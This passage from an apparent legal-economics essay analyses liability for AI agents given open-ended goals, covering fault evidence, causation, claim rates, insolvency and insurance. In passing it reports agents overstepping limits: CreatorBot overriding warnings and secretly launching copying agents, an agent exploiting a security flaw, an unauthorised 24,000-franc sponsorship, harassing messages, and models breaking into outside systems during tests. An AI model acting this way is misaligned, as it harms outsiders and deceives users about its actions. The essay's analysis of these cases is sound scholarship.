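In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that courts examine an agent's goal to assess the fault of the people who gave it that goal. Three features of the system would stand in for the usual elements of fault: what it pursues for intent, what it was able to predict for foresight, and its safeguards for care. The evidence would include reward functions, the data used to adjust a model for a particular job, logs and safety tests.

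The next step is to draw a diagram in which people, companies and AI systems are points, and arrows show who designed, instructed or launched what. The court gives each arrow a heavy, moderate or light weight according to the three substitutes. An AI system can't owe damages, so the blame falls on the people and companies whose arrows lead to that system.

In the main example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. Discovery shows that the developer rewarded CreatorBot for gathering data quickly and gave legal compliance a lower priority. The developer had found in testing that illegal copying was the most efficient method, and CreatorBot's logs contain warnings that the agent overrode. The developer's arrow is therefore heavy. The user's is light, because the request was innocent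 and CreatorBot never disclosed that it had launched other agents. If the user had told CreatorBot to get past a competitor's access restrictions, the user's arrow would be heavy too.

Mukherjee and Chang come closer than Ayres and Balkin to treating an open-ended goal as evidence of fault. They say that an instruction to "maximize user engagement at all costs" might point towards recklessness or negligence, though not towards a specific intent to harm. A claimant could make the same argument about an instruction to maximise cash. But the supplier could reply that its instruction was as lawful and general as the request for a market report, and so should be given little weight. The framework doesn't establish which comparison is better.

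The CreatorBot case is also unusually easy because the imagined documents contain all the evidence a claimant could want. A reward function may show what a pricing program is for, but it is much less informative about a model trained on thousands of unrelated tasks. A judge can't directly read goals that are only implicit in training data.

One of the real cases in the article is the October 2023 accident in San Francisco in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had thrown her into its path. The robotaxi's software misclassified the collision and began its standard manoeuvre for pulling over. Investigators could identify that narrow goal, but much of the evidence came from regulators' documents and an investigation commissioned by Cruise's board, and the caterer would have no such help. Secrecy can also prevent outsiders from learning how a system works.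 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a proprietary risk score in sentencing, with warnings, although the defendant couldn't examine how it worked.

Mukherjee and Chang believe that autonomy hides human fault so well that existing legal doctrines fail. Herbosch calls this general view technological exceptionalism and thinks too many scholars assume it. The Air Canada ruling supports Herbosch, since the tribunal found the airline careless without learning how the chatbot worked internally. For ordinary claims against deployers, the agent's instruction, permissions and trace will often be enough evidence. Mukherjee and Chang's method would be more useful in claims against developers, if claimants could get the documents.

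### Measuring agency inside the model

None of the evidence so far directly shows what tendencies a model has learned. Boddy and Joseph hope to detect them by scoring the model's internal activity for the three traits they would use to set insurance premiums: rigid preferences, independent operation and persistence.

The tool is a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier. Researchers would run a model through many multi-step scenarios, some showing high persistence and some low. They would record the numbers inside the model at each step and train the probe to tell high persistence from low. The probe could then score the model's persistence on a new task.

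A second probe would supply a direction in which to push those numbers. If *h* is the model's internal state at a chosen layer, *v* is the direction for persistence and *α* is the strength of the push, the system replaces *h* with *h* + *αv*. It adjusts *α* until the first probe's score reaches a target between −1 and 1. Each trait would then have its own slider, so a hospital could, for example, turn down its agent's independence.

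Nobody has shown that this works for agency, and Boddy and Joseph report no experiments. They build on research by Chen and colleagues, who used probes to read and alter a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status. Such representations may be much easier to locate than a model's tendency to persist through a long task.

Even a reliable score wouldn't show whether a goal was bounded, since a persistent agent can still have a stopping point. Boddy and Joseph themselves would give agents in critical infrastructure high persistence for reliability, along with low independence. The score could still help with the model that ignores its limit, because it might reveal that tendency before anyone wrote an instruction.

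To use a probe in court, the claimant would need the version of the model that did the damage. Anyone can download an openly released model, but a developer would have to grant access to a private one. US federal courts also screen expert evidence for reliability, and a method with no published tests would probably fail.

### Letting outcomes carry the price

Supporters of strict liability can answer that none of this is necessary, because a supplier that expects to pay for any loss its agent causes will compare the two agents itself. The court only has to establish that the agent caused the loss and how large the loss was. This is the rule's main attraction for a technology that courts understand poorly.

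Courts can sometimes find negligence without examining an AI system's inner workings. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts needn't always "pierce the black box". If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone.

The answer is convincing for losses that happen often enough to leave a record. If an open-ended agent causes a loss of 100,000 once in every 2,500 tasks, a firm running many thousands of tasks will soon discover that the agent is expensive, without needing to understand why.

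It fails for disasters that haven't happened yet. Suppose both agents instead cause ordinary losses of 2 per task, but the open-ended agent also has a 1 in 10 million chance per task of causing a loss of 380 million, perhaps by disabling a payment network to stop a customer moving its money. That risk adds 38 per task, so the agent's expected harm is still 40. A supplier that knew this and expected to pay in full would still choose the bounded agent.

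But suppose firms have together run the open-ended agent a million times. There is about a 90% chance that the disaster has never occurred. A supplier relying on past claims would see harm of 2 from each agent, expect to gain 73 from the open-ended one and choose it. Better statistics wouldn't help, because after a million tasks without a disaster, the usual 95% confidence limit still allows a rate of about 3 in a million. The unseen harm could therefore be anywhere from nothing to 1,140 per task, and the choice between the agents depends on whether it exceeds 30.

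A firm can try to forecast the disasters an agent might cause, as engineers do for nuclear plants. To do so, it would have to examine what the agent is trying to achieve, what it can access and how it behaves when blocked. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to examine the agent's goals, but that job then falls to the deployer, or to an insurer that asks about them before selling cover. Neither the deployer nor the developer can make a good forecast alone, because the deployer has the instruction and the permissions, while the developer has the training records and most of the test results.

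Reports of near misses would help both of them, but a system that responds only to losses gives nobody a reason to make one. The Australian agent allegedly used a security flaw against a stranger to satisfy a small request, and Andrew would be liable for at most the price of a place in a gym class. An agent that did the same to a hospital's waiting list could cause someone's death. The Australian Signals Directorate warned other users, advising them to keep agents to low-risk tasks, avoid giving them broad access and have a person approve their actions.

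## Tracing harm to the breadth of a goal

A claimant who can prove what an agent's goal was still has to prove causation. Strict liability requires showing only that the agent caused the loss. A negligence claim that blames an open-ended goal also requires showing that a bounded agent would have avoided the loss. A design-defect claim that relies on a safer alternative design requires much the same proof.

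Herbosch thinks this comparison is difficult because even a well-made agent sometimes goes wrong. A deployer can also argue that without the agent it would have used a person, who might have made the same mistake. But he thinks the problem is familiar from medical cases, where it is often unclear how a patient would have fared with better treatment.

### A customer who has already paid

Suppose a builder has paid the supplier's invoice, but the supplier's accounts still show it as unpaid. The cash-recovery agent sends three reminders, which cost the builder 100 in staff time. It then sends dozens more and reports the builder to a credit agency. The builder loses a loan, at a cost of 9,900. The reminder agent would have stopped after three reminders. Leaving aside the limits on claims for financial loss, the supplier owes 10,000 if strictly liable, and 9,900 if its only fault was the open-ended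 goal.

The comparison is easy here because the step that caused the loss came after the point where a bounded agent would have stopped. If the bank had withdrawn the loan because of the second reminder, a bounded agent would have caused the same loss. In that case, the builder could still blame the supplier's bookkeeping, but not the breadth of the goal.

Tracing harm to a broad goal is much harder when either agent might have caused the damage. Suppose that, when the accounts are wrong, the bounded agent copies a reminder to the builder's bank 30% of the time and the open-ended agent does so 50% of the time, and that the builder loses a loan each time. Out of ten such errors, the open-ended agent causes five losses, and the bounded agent would have caused three. If those three are among the five, the chance that the broad goal made the difference to any particular victim is only 40%. US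 courts require causation to be more likely than not, so all five victims would lose a claim based on the goal.

If the open-ended agent did this 70% of the time, the broad goal would cause four of its seven losses, or 57%. All seven victims would win, including the three whom a bounded agent would also have harmed. The supplier therefore pays nothing for the extra risk until the open-ended agent is more than twice as dangerous as the bounded one, and above that threshold it pays for more than the extra risk.

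Some courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery. If a court applied this approach to the first set of figures, each of the five victims would receive 40% of their loss. The supplier would pay for two full losses in total, which equals the extra harm from the open-ended goal. Herbosch notes that courts use this approach mainly in medical negligence, and suggests either extending it to AI harm or shifting the burden of proof to the defendant, as the European Union once proposed.

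### Running the agent again

These percentages could come from repeated simulated runs, like those a design-defect claimant might use. A single rerun would prove little because an agent can behave differently across trials of the same prompt, as Gabison and Xian point out.

The number of runs the expert needs depends on where each run starts. If the accounting error occurs in one run in 1,000, one agent causes this loss in 3 runs per 10,000 and the other in 5. The expert would need about 157,000 runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Starting every run with the error already in the accounts would reduce this to about 90 runs of each agent.

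*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system that tests what caused an outcome by changing part of an agent's recorded history and replaying the rest. The replay is exact only if the model's weights, the software and the simulated environment are all fixed. Even then, the server must run one replay at a time, because processing several together slightly changes the arithmetic. If a vendor hosts the model, an expert can only repeat the replay and report a range of results, along with a measure of how closely the reruns follow the record.

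Audita removes or changes particular messages. To test the breadth of a goal, an expert would have to replace the instruction itself, and the replay might depart from the record within a few steps. The expert would then have to guess how the builder and the bank would have replied to messages they never received.

### Several agents and several firms

Suppose the supplier's agent gets the builder's contact details from a data company's agent and later passes the debt to a collection agency's agent. If the builder loses the loan, each firm can blame the others. A court would need to know which agent made the decisive mistake. It would also need to know when, because the builder's claim depends on whether a bounded agent would have stopped before then.

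Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested whether language models can find such mistakes. They gave the models transcripts of agent teams that had reached a wrong answer and asked for the earliest step responsible. On transcripts averaging 29 steps, the best model named the right agent in 82% of cases, but no model found the right step in more than 39%. These figures are rough, because the percentages imply only 28 long transcripts. On transcripts averaging nine steps, the best results were 67% for the agent and 52% for the step.

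The tools may improve. Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of several small models. For one model, the classifier found the failing step in 48% of the shorter transcripts, compared with at most 14% for the model's own answers. But a wrong answer to a test question is a clearer failure than a wrongly reported debt, and an opposing expert would challenge even 80% accuracy.

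Sometimes either of two mistakes would have been enough to cause the harm. If the supplier's agent and the collection agency's agent both report the builder as a defaulter, each firm can say that the bank would have cancelled the loan anyway. Lawyers can answer this with the NESS test, under which an act counts as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Both reports meet that test. Du and Chen's system gives the same result in the cases they studied and assigns each firm a responsibility score of one half. It can also find that someone breached a duty but that the breach made no difference, which is the right verdict on an open-ended goal when the second reminder caused all the harm.

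A firm that carelessly chooses an unsuitable agent could face a claim for negligent selection. If that agent then recruits others, Gabison and Xian think the claim is more likely to be for negligent supervision. An open-ended agent has more reason to keep recruiting help, so the firm has more to supervise.

### Saying which agent acted

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a householder in 2030 who accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant creates 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI says that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the one that approved the connection. "Optimise the connection" is a goal with no obvious stopping point, but without knowing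 which agent did what, the householder could hardly show that the breadth of the request caused the harm.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish thin identity, which links an AI's action to a responsible human, from thick identity, which separates AI agents from one another by their goals. Thick identity is harder to establish because copies of one model may work for different people, models from several companies may act as one team, and an agent may persist while its developer replaces its model and instructions.

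Thin identity is mostly enough to influence a deployer's choice of goal, because the supplier pays for what its agents do whether the court counts one agent or 17. Arbel and colleagues also want thick identity, so that the law can give AI agents incentives of their own. They propose the "A-corp", a company that AIs run and identified humans own. It could act only through a digital certificate, so every official act would lead back to its owners. They expect governments would have to require A-corps, since people who fear liability prefer agents that are hard to trace.

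Victims often can't establish even thin identity. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to reduce cancellations, discovers that guilt-laden messages work, and begins harassing people. The recipients see the messages, while the company that hosts the model has records linking the model's activity to an account but doesn't know which records matter. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, each company investigated separately, and the source became clear only when they connected their investigations.

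Chocron and colleagues suggest planting a distinctive code where the agent will read it, for example in a reply to one of its messages. An authority such as the police would then ask the model's host to search its records for that code within a short period. The method doesn't work if the operator runs the model on its own computers. The agent must also still be reading messages, so the method suits an agent that keeps running better than one that has done its damage and stopped.

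### Logs and identifiers as evidence

Ordinary logs are poorly suited to these problems because engineers design them for fixing faults. Du and Chen point out that such logs may not show who wrote an entry, the order of the entries, or whether any are missing. In their system, each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acts on, and a shared record makes later changes detectable. This works only if the agents influence each other through the recorded channel and nobody steals their signing keys.

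*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends recording the whole chain of actions, which AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, already requires. It also recommends giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier and agreeing in advance which firm is accountable for what. If the supplier and the collection agency have made such an agreement, the builder's claim depends less on identifying the one decisive agent.

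Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would have courts ask four questions about the harmful step in the log:

- Did a human set an overall objective?
- Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that objective to the step?
- Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
- Was it high-risk, for instance because it was irreversible or affected outsiders, and did the agent take it without asking?

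Yao applies them to the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed overnight to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Heyneman eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. If the log connects the sponsorship to his request, Yao treats the sponsorship as an unauthorised means to an authorised end.

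These questions test whether a harmful step followed from the goal, but not whether a narrower goal would have prevented it. Heyneman's request had an end, and a spending limit would have helped him more than a different objective. Yao also compares a user who specifies only the result to someone who hires an independent contractor and generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods. A supplier would then benefit from giving a vague instruction. Yao would hold the developer or deployer responsible for giving the agent such unrestricted abilities, so the supplier might still be liable as the deployer, but more because of the agent's permissions than its goal.

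Whoever controls the logging can benefit from keeping poor records. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against that party, or make it disprove the claim. Herbosch suggests making adequate logging part of the duty of care. If a missing log led the court to presume that a bounded agent would have avoided the loss, the supplier would have a strong reason to keep logs. The new EU product liability rules contain similar presumptions, though not about goals.

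### Losses too small to claim

Better evidence doesn't help if nobody sues. Suppose the agent wrongly chases 10,000 customers and wastes $20 of each one's time. The total loss is $200,000, but few people would hire a lawyer over $20.

Let *q* be the share of the harm that the supplier expects to pay for, whichever agent it uses. On the original figures, the supplier switches to the bounded agent only if *q* is above about 0.79, where the open-ended agent's extra charge of 38*q* exceeds its extra value of 30. The share for the open-ended agent matters most. Even if the supplier paid for none of the harm from the bounded agent, it would switch only if it expected to pay for more than 75% of the harm from the open-ended one.

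Injured people claim much less often than that. Hensler, Marquis and colleagues (1991) found in *Accidental Injury Compensation in the United States* that only 19% of people injured in accidents even considered a liability claim. A more recent RAND survey, described in a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, found that 29% of people injured or made ill at work had filed for workers' compensation. The most common reason for not filing was that the injury was nobody's fault, although workers' compensation doesn't require fault.

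Claims rates are lower still for small consumer losses. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) studied 149 class action settlements, including 15 debt collection cases, according to LexBlog. The median claims rate was 9% and the average weighted by size was 4%, according to *Take Notice*, a summary by the law firm Carlton Fields. The median was 16% when organisers mailed people a packet and 3% when they sent an email.

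| Rate used as a stand-in for *q* | *q* | Extra cost of the open-ended agent per task (30 needed) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Workplace injuries: filed for compensation (Jotwell) | 29% | 11.0 |
| Accidental injuries: considered a claim (Hensler and colleagues) | 19% | 7.2 |
| Class settlements: median claims rate (Carlton Fields) | 9% | 3.4 |
| Class settlements: weighted average (Carlton Fields) | 4% | 1.5 |

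These figures are only rough proxies for *q*, because *q* is a share of money and the surveys count people. The true share could be higher, since badly hurt people are more likely to claim and a sued firm also has legal costs. It could also be lower, since many people who consider a claim never make one and settlements often pay less than the full loss. These corrections would have to be enormous to close the gap. Liability could still change close decisions. At 19%, for example, a firm would give up an open-ended agent worth up to 7 more per task.

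Liability gives the supplier more reason to choose a bounded agent when the harm falls on a few people who lose a lot. Suppose the supplier pays for 90% of large, concentrated losses and 10% of small, scattered ones. It would then choose the bounded agent only if at least 86% of the harm from each agent was concentrated. An agent that shuts down machinery might meet that condition, but an agent that sends emails to thousands of people probably wouldn't.

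### Losses that the law does not count

Some victims have no claim even if they are willing to sue. Under the economic loss rule, people usually can't claim in negligence for financial loss unless it results from injury to them or damage to their property. The caterer can claim for spoiled food, but a wedding planner who loses a booking because the caterer can't deliver usually can't claim anything. Courts adopted the rule largely because financial losses spread from person to person with no natural limit.

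The builder's lost loan is this kind of loss. The builder may still be able to sue, for example under its contract with the supplier, which a stranger wouldn't have, or for defamation over the false credit report. Product liability wouldn't help, since Herbosch lists its failure to cover economic harm among its main shortcomings. Most versions of strict liability wouldn't help either, because they apply to physical harm. Tort law therefore offers its weakest protection against much of the harm done by agents that work through messages and payments.

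Open-ended agents can also have effects that aren't legal injuries. Suppose one firm tells its agent to win as much of the market as possible, and another tells its agent to gain as much influence as possible over local planning policy. The first agent answers every enquiry within seconds and undercuts every rival. The second sends officials thousands of accurate, well-argued letters. Rivals lose sales and residents lose influence, but fair competition and honest lobbying are lawful. Competition law may apply once a firm colludes or abuses its power, but the firm could strengthen its position for years before that.

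For effects like these, *q* is zero under every liability rule, so liability premiums won't reflect them either. An agent whose goal has no end is especially likely to produce them, since no number of customers or amount of influence is ever enough. Some people would regard these effects as ordinary success, so whether to restrain them is a question for legislators rather than accident law.

### Charging for scattered harm

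A class action lets many people with similar claims sue together. If an agent was given a broad goal, everyone it pursued can point to the same instruction, so a court could decide once whether giving that instruction was careless. The members would still differ in what they lost and in whether a bounded agent would have spared them. The actuary James Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, cites a similar grouped claim against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. In May 2025 a US court allowed that claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action.

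Firms can often block class actions by putting arbitration clauses in their contracts. Paperwork also discourages people from collecting settlement money. A US consumer regulator found that claims fell by nearly 90% when class members had to supply documents, according to JD Supra. Automatic payment avoids the forms, but Bloomberg Law reports that people cashed only 55% of the cheques sent directly to them in class settlements. An agent's log could at least show whom the agent had contacted and how often.

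A public agency can act without waiting for victims. In 2024 the FTC used companies' own data to send refunds in 26 cases. At the time of its report, 59% of eligible people had cashed their payments, with an average of 81% in cases where the first round of payments was complete. The supplier's choice of agent depends on what it has to pay, whether or not people cash their cheques. But an agency can pursue only a few firms, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the FTC to obtain refunds through the courts.

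Fines can make up for the cases that an agency misses. If it catches a quarter of the harm, a fine of four times the loss makes the expected fine equal to the loss. This requires the agency to estimate how much harm it misses and the firm to be able to pay. A fine also requires an offence, so it can't be applied to lawful gains in influence.

Market-share liability deals with harm whose source nobody can identify. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women sued over DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, but couldn't tell which company had made it. California's Supreme Court let them recover from the manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. Arbel and colleagues mention a starker example of collective liability, in which a Brazilian court ordered both identical twins to support a child because a DNA test couldn't show which was the father.

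US courts have mostly confined market-share liability to practically identical products, such as the drug DES, and agents with different instructions don't fit that description. The rule also gives each firm little reason to choose a safer goal. Suppose ten suppliers of equal size each pay a tenth of the harm that all their agents cause. A supplier that switches to a bounded agent prevents 38 of expected harm per task, but it saves only 3.8 itself and gives up 30 in value. All ten therefore keep their open-ended agents, although together they pay for all the harm. A court could instead adjust each firm's share for the riskiness of its agents, but it would need the agents' instructions and logs, and with those it could often identify the responsible firm.

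## Deployers and developers who cannot pay

Victims who sue and win can collect only what the defendant has. A defendant with too few assets to pay the damages it may owe is called judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how a shortage of assets changes behaviour before any accident happens. A person with $30,000 who might cause a loss of $100,000 treats it as a loss of $30,000, because he can't lose more than he owns.

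So far the supplier has had enough money to pay for any loss its agents caused. If it has only 25,000, it can still cover the bounded agent's possible loss of 1,000, so the expected charge for that agent stays at 2 per task. But if the open-ended agent causes its loss of 100,000, the supplier will pay 25,000 and the victims will bear the rest. The chance of that loss is 1 in 2,500, so the supplier's expected charge falls from 40 to 10. Under strict liability the supplier now gains 65 from the open-ended agent and 43 from the bounded one. It would need more than 80,000 in assets to gain more from the bounded agent.

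### Why rare, huge losses escape

In Shavell's model, an injurer who spends *x* on care has a probability *p(x)* of causing a loss *ℓ*. The best level of care minimises *x* + *p(x)ℓ*. But a strictly liable, risk-neutral injurer whose assets *y* are less than *ℓ* minimises *x* + *p(x)y*, so he takes too little care and engages in activities that aren't worth their expected harm. Shavell's example is an electricity company worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in damage.

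The supplier would also take less care. Having a person approve the open-ended agent's drastic steps costs 10 per task and halves the chance of the large loss. That saves a rich supplier 20 in expected damages but this one only 5, so this supplier would skip the approval.

The gap between harm and charge grows with the size of the loss. Each risk below has the same expected harm.

| Size of loss | Chance per task | Expected harm | Expected charge to a supplier with 25,000 |
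|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1 in 25 | 40 | 40 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 40 | 10 |
| 10 million | 1 in 250,000 | 40 | 0.10 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 25 million | 40 | 0.001 |

Liability therefore discourages small, frequent losses much better than rare, enormous ones. If open-ended agents do most of their damage through occasional disasters, as the supplier's agent does, liability is least effective against the losses that cause most of the damage.

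### Individuals, small firms and subsidiaries

How much damage an agent can do depends on its capability and permissions, not on its owner's wealth. An individual can run an agent with access to email and payments, as the Australian gym member did. Such an agent could easily cause more harm than a household could pay for.

A rich company can also limit its liability by running the agent through a subsidiary with few assets. Suppose the supplier sets up a collections company with assets of 5,000. The subsidiary's expected charge is then 2 per task for either agent, although the open-ended one does twenty times as much harm. This is easy to arrange in the United States because, as Shavell found, state laws typically set no minimum capital for a new company.

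Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, proves that among injurers who can't pay in full, the poorest take the least care. They also have the weakest reason to stay out of an activity that does more harm than good. This suggests that poorly funded deployers may adopt the riskiest agents first. Competition could make this worse. A supplier with 25,000 in assets gains 65 per task, while a rich rival using the bounded agent gains 43, so the poorer firm can cut its prices and take the rival's customers.

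That is a prediction from theory, and there are reasons to doubt it. An owner who has put everything into a small business may fear losing it more than a manager fears the failure of a large one. Large firms also have more money and staff for building agents. Perhaps small firms will be more willing to set open-ended goals, while large firms will have the permissions that could make such a goal disastrous.

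### Developers facing losses beyond their worth

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its finances in October 2026 when it filed to sell shares to the public. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its money on hand at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the commitments at $750 billion and noted that Anthropic must pay some of this regardless of demand for its products. If Anthropic went bankrupt after a disaster, its computing suppliers could claim against the same assets as the victims.

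The cost of an AI catastrophe is far more speculative. Ramakrishnan uses losses of $1 trillion and $5 trillion, but only to illustrate an argument. Anthropic's $131 billion would cover about 13% of the smaller loss and less than 3% of the larger, assuming no other creditor took a share.

The company's owners could lose more than its cash, because their shares could become worthless. That gives them a stronger reason to avoid a catastrophe, but the shares' value wouldn't do much to compensate the victims. It depends mainly on the profits investors expect in the future, which a catastrophe could destroy just when the victims needed the money.

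Insurance may not fill the gap. Anthropic told investors that a severe AI incident could cause more harm than all insurers together could cover, or would know how to cover, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company has also promised some uncapped indemnities, and that its insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That settlement was only about 1% of its cash, so its insurance can fall short even for losses much smaller than a catastrophe.

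### Negligence when insolvency looms

Ramakrishnan thinks the risk of insolvency is a reason to prefer negligence to strict liability. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt it, so it has no reason to give up the extra profit. Under negligence, a developer that chose the safer release might persuade a jury that it had been careful, and it would then owe nothing. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, but not under strict liability, the developer's lawyers could tell its leaders that good safety practice offers some protection from ruin.

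Shavell reached the same conclusion in 1986, assuming that courts set the right standard of care. Taking more care only makes an injurer less likely to have to pay under strict liability, whereas taking enough care removes liability completely under negligence. For the supplier's open-ended agent, the approval step halves the expected charge under strict liability, which saves more than 10 only if the supplier has assets above 50,000. If negligence law requires only this step, taking it removes the whole charge, and the supplier saves more than 10 with any assets above 25,000.

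In Ramakrishnan's second example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion in damage and can choose among three sets of safety measures. The last two columns below follow from his figures.

| Safety measures | Cost | Risk of disaster | Expected harm | Expected charge under strict liability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,000m | $50m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,000m | $25m |
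| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $200m | $5m |

Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic measures, which cost it $60 million in all. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the others. His figures support this for the advanced measures. If a court would accept them as reasonable care, the developer pays $50 million for them and owes no damages.

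Learned Hand's formula would require the comprehensive measures, since they cost $150 million more than the advanced ones and prevent another $800 million of expected harm. But if courts insist on them, the developer has to spend $190 million more than the basic measures cost to avoid an expected liability of $50 million. On financial grounds alone, it will go back to the basic measures and risk being held liable, though fear for its reputation might change that. A demanding standard of care can therefore lead a defendant with too little to lose to take less care than it would under a lower standard.

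Shavell's result also assumes that care costs effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) finds that when care costs money, strict liability produces more care than negligence does. Part of the reason may be that if an accident bankrupts a firm, any money it saved by skipping precautions goes to its victims anyway, which makes precautions effectively cheaper. Most AI safety work costs money, but Shavell points out that this effect shrinks as the probability of harm falls, so it probably does little to weaken Ramakrishnan's argument about rare catastrophes.

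Negligence has less effect on the choice of goal. Even a supplier certain that a court would find the open-ended goal careless would need more than 75,000 in assets before it switched to the bounded agent, compared with 80,000 under strict liability. The two thresholds are close because the bounded agent does so little harm that avoiding liability for that harm saves the supplier only 2 per task.

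### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

The supplier with 25,000 is unlikely to insure the open-ended agent voluntarily. A fair premium for full cover would be 40 per task, of which 30 would pay for harm that victims would otherwise bear. Shavell shows that a risk-neutral injurer in this position never buys insurance, and that a risk-averse one buys it only if his assets exceed a certain level.

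The law could require insurance, as most US states do for cars. If the insurer charged 40 for the open-ended agent and 2 for the bounded one, the supplier would gain 35 from the open-ended agent and 43 from the bounded one. It would therefore choose the bounded agent, as a rich supplier would.

That works only if the insurer can tell which agent it is covering. If it can't, compulsory insurance may even reduce care. Shavell's 2005 article describes a person with $200,000 who could face a $1 million liability and pays $30,000 for $500,000 of cover. An accident would still ruin him, but he now has only $170,000 to lose, so he has less reason to be careful. This effect comes from the premium, not from ordinary moral hazard, because an accident would take everything he had left whether or not he was insured.

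Compulsory insurance might also correct for overconfidence. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that the most successful AI developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks, a form of the winner's curse. The term comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated what the item is worth. Compulsory insurance would make such a developer pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the risk.

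Another remedy is to let firms run risky agents only if they own enough to pay for the damage. This requirement doesn't weaken anyone's incentive to take care, but it shuts out firms that could have operated safely. A minimum of 100,000 in assets would stop a small supplier from using even the reminder agent, whose worst loss is 1,000. Under compulsory insurance, the supplier could use that agent for a premium of 2 per task. The state could set a lower asset requirement for bounded agents, but it would then have to check every deployer's goal.

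Shavell concludes that the best compulsory insurance rule is better than the best minimum-asset rule if insurers can observe how careful people are. If they can't, either may be better. He also finds that the best asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm, because a requirement equal to the harm would exclude too many people whose activities are worthwhile.

### Making a richer firm pay

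The law can also extend liability to a party with more money. Shavell's examples include parents, general contractors, holding companies and lenders. If the supplier were liable for its collections subsidiary and could pay in full, the expected charge for the open-ended agent would return to 40. US courts can already hold shareholders liable for a company's debts (known as piercing the corporate veil), but they do it sparingly.

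An independent small deployer has no parent company to pay what it can't, so the obvious alternative is the developer. Suppose the developer has to cover the shortfall. If the supplier has assets of 25,000, the shortfall is 75,000, or 30 per task. If the developer adds 30 to the price of open-ended use, the supplier's gain from it falls from 65 to 35, and the supplier switches to the bounded agent. If the developer can't tell open-ended use from bounded use and adds 15 to the price of both, the supplier gains 50 from the open-ended agent and 28 from the bounded one, so it keeps using the open-ended agent.

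Developers are better placed than most lenders to tell the difference, because many of them run the model on their own servers. They could also refuse to serve deployers without insurance. But extending liability can have side effects. Shavell cites research suggesting that firms may reduce their own capital to limit what they could lose. He also cites findings that a liable lender will charge more for its loans, which leaves the borrower with less at stake.

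Direct regulation does not depend on a firm's assets, since a rule requiring a spending limit or human approval applies to poor and rich firms alike. But Shavell argues that a firm that follows the rules pays nothing for the harm it still causes, and so does too much of the activity.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability for AI developers, wants courts to collect some of the damages for an AI disaster before it happens. When an AI system causes a small accident that suggests a much larger one could have happened, Weil would have the court add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the defendant took.

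Suppose the supplier's open-ended agent has a minor accident every 250 tasks, and ten minor accidents for every disaster. The supplier can't pay 75,000 of the damage from a disaster. A court could add a tenth of that, 7,500, to the damages for each minor accident. This adds 30 per task to the supplier's expected charge, bringing the total back to 40. The supplier can afford 7,500, so its lack of assets no longer protects it. The extra money would also give victims of small accidents a reason to sue.

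Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises four objections:

- Courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and doing so might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process.
- It may be hard to find small harms that really do indicate an uninsurable risk.
- Estimates by judges and juries would vary widely and ignore much of the available information.
- The resulting signal would be so indirect that firms might prefer to spend money on lawyers instead of safety.

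Mills reports incidents that might count as such accidents. During cybersecurity tests, four of Anthropic's models got into other organisations' real systems without authorisation. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. A court would have to estimate how many such break-ins to expect for each catastrophe. In the supplier's case, if the true figure were one hundred and the court assumed ten, it would charge ten times too much.

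The rule would also give developers a reason to hide near misses. A developer that now discloses a break-in might keep quiet if disclosure could lead to an award many times larger than the damage.

### The nuclear model

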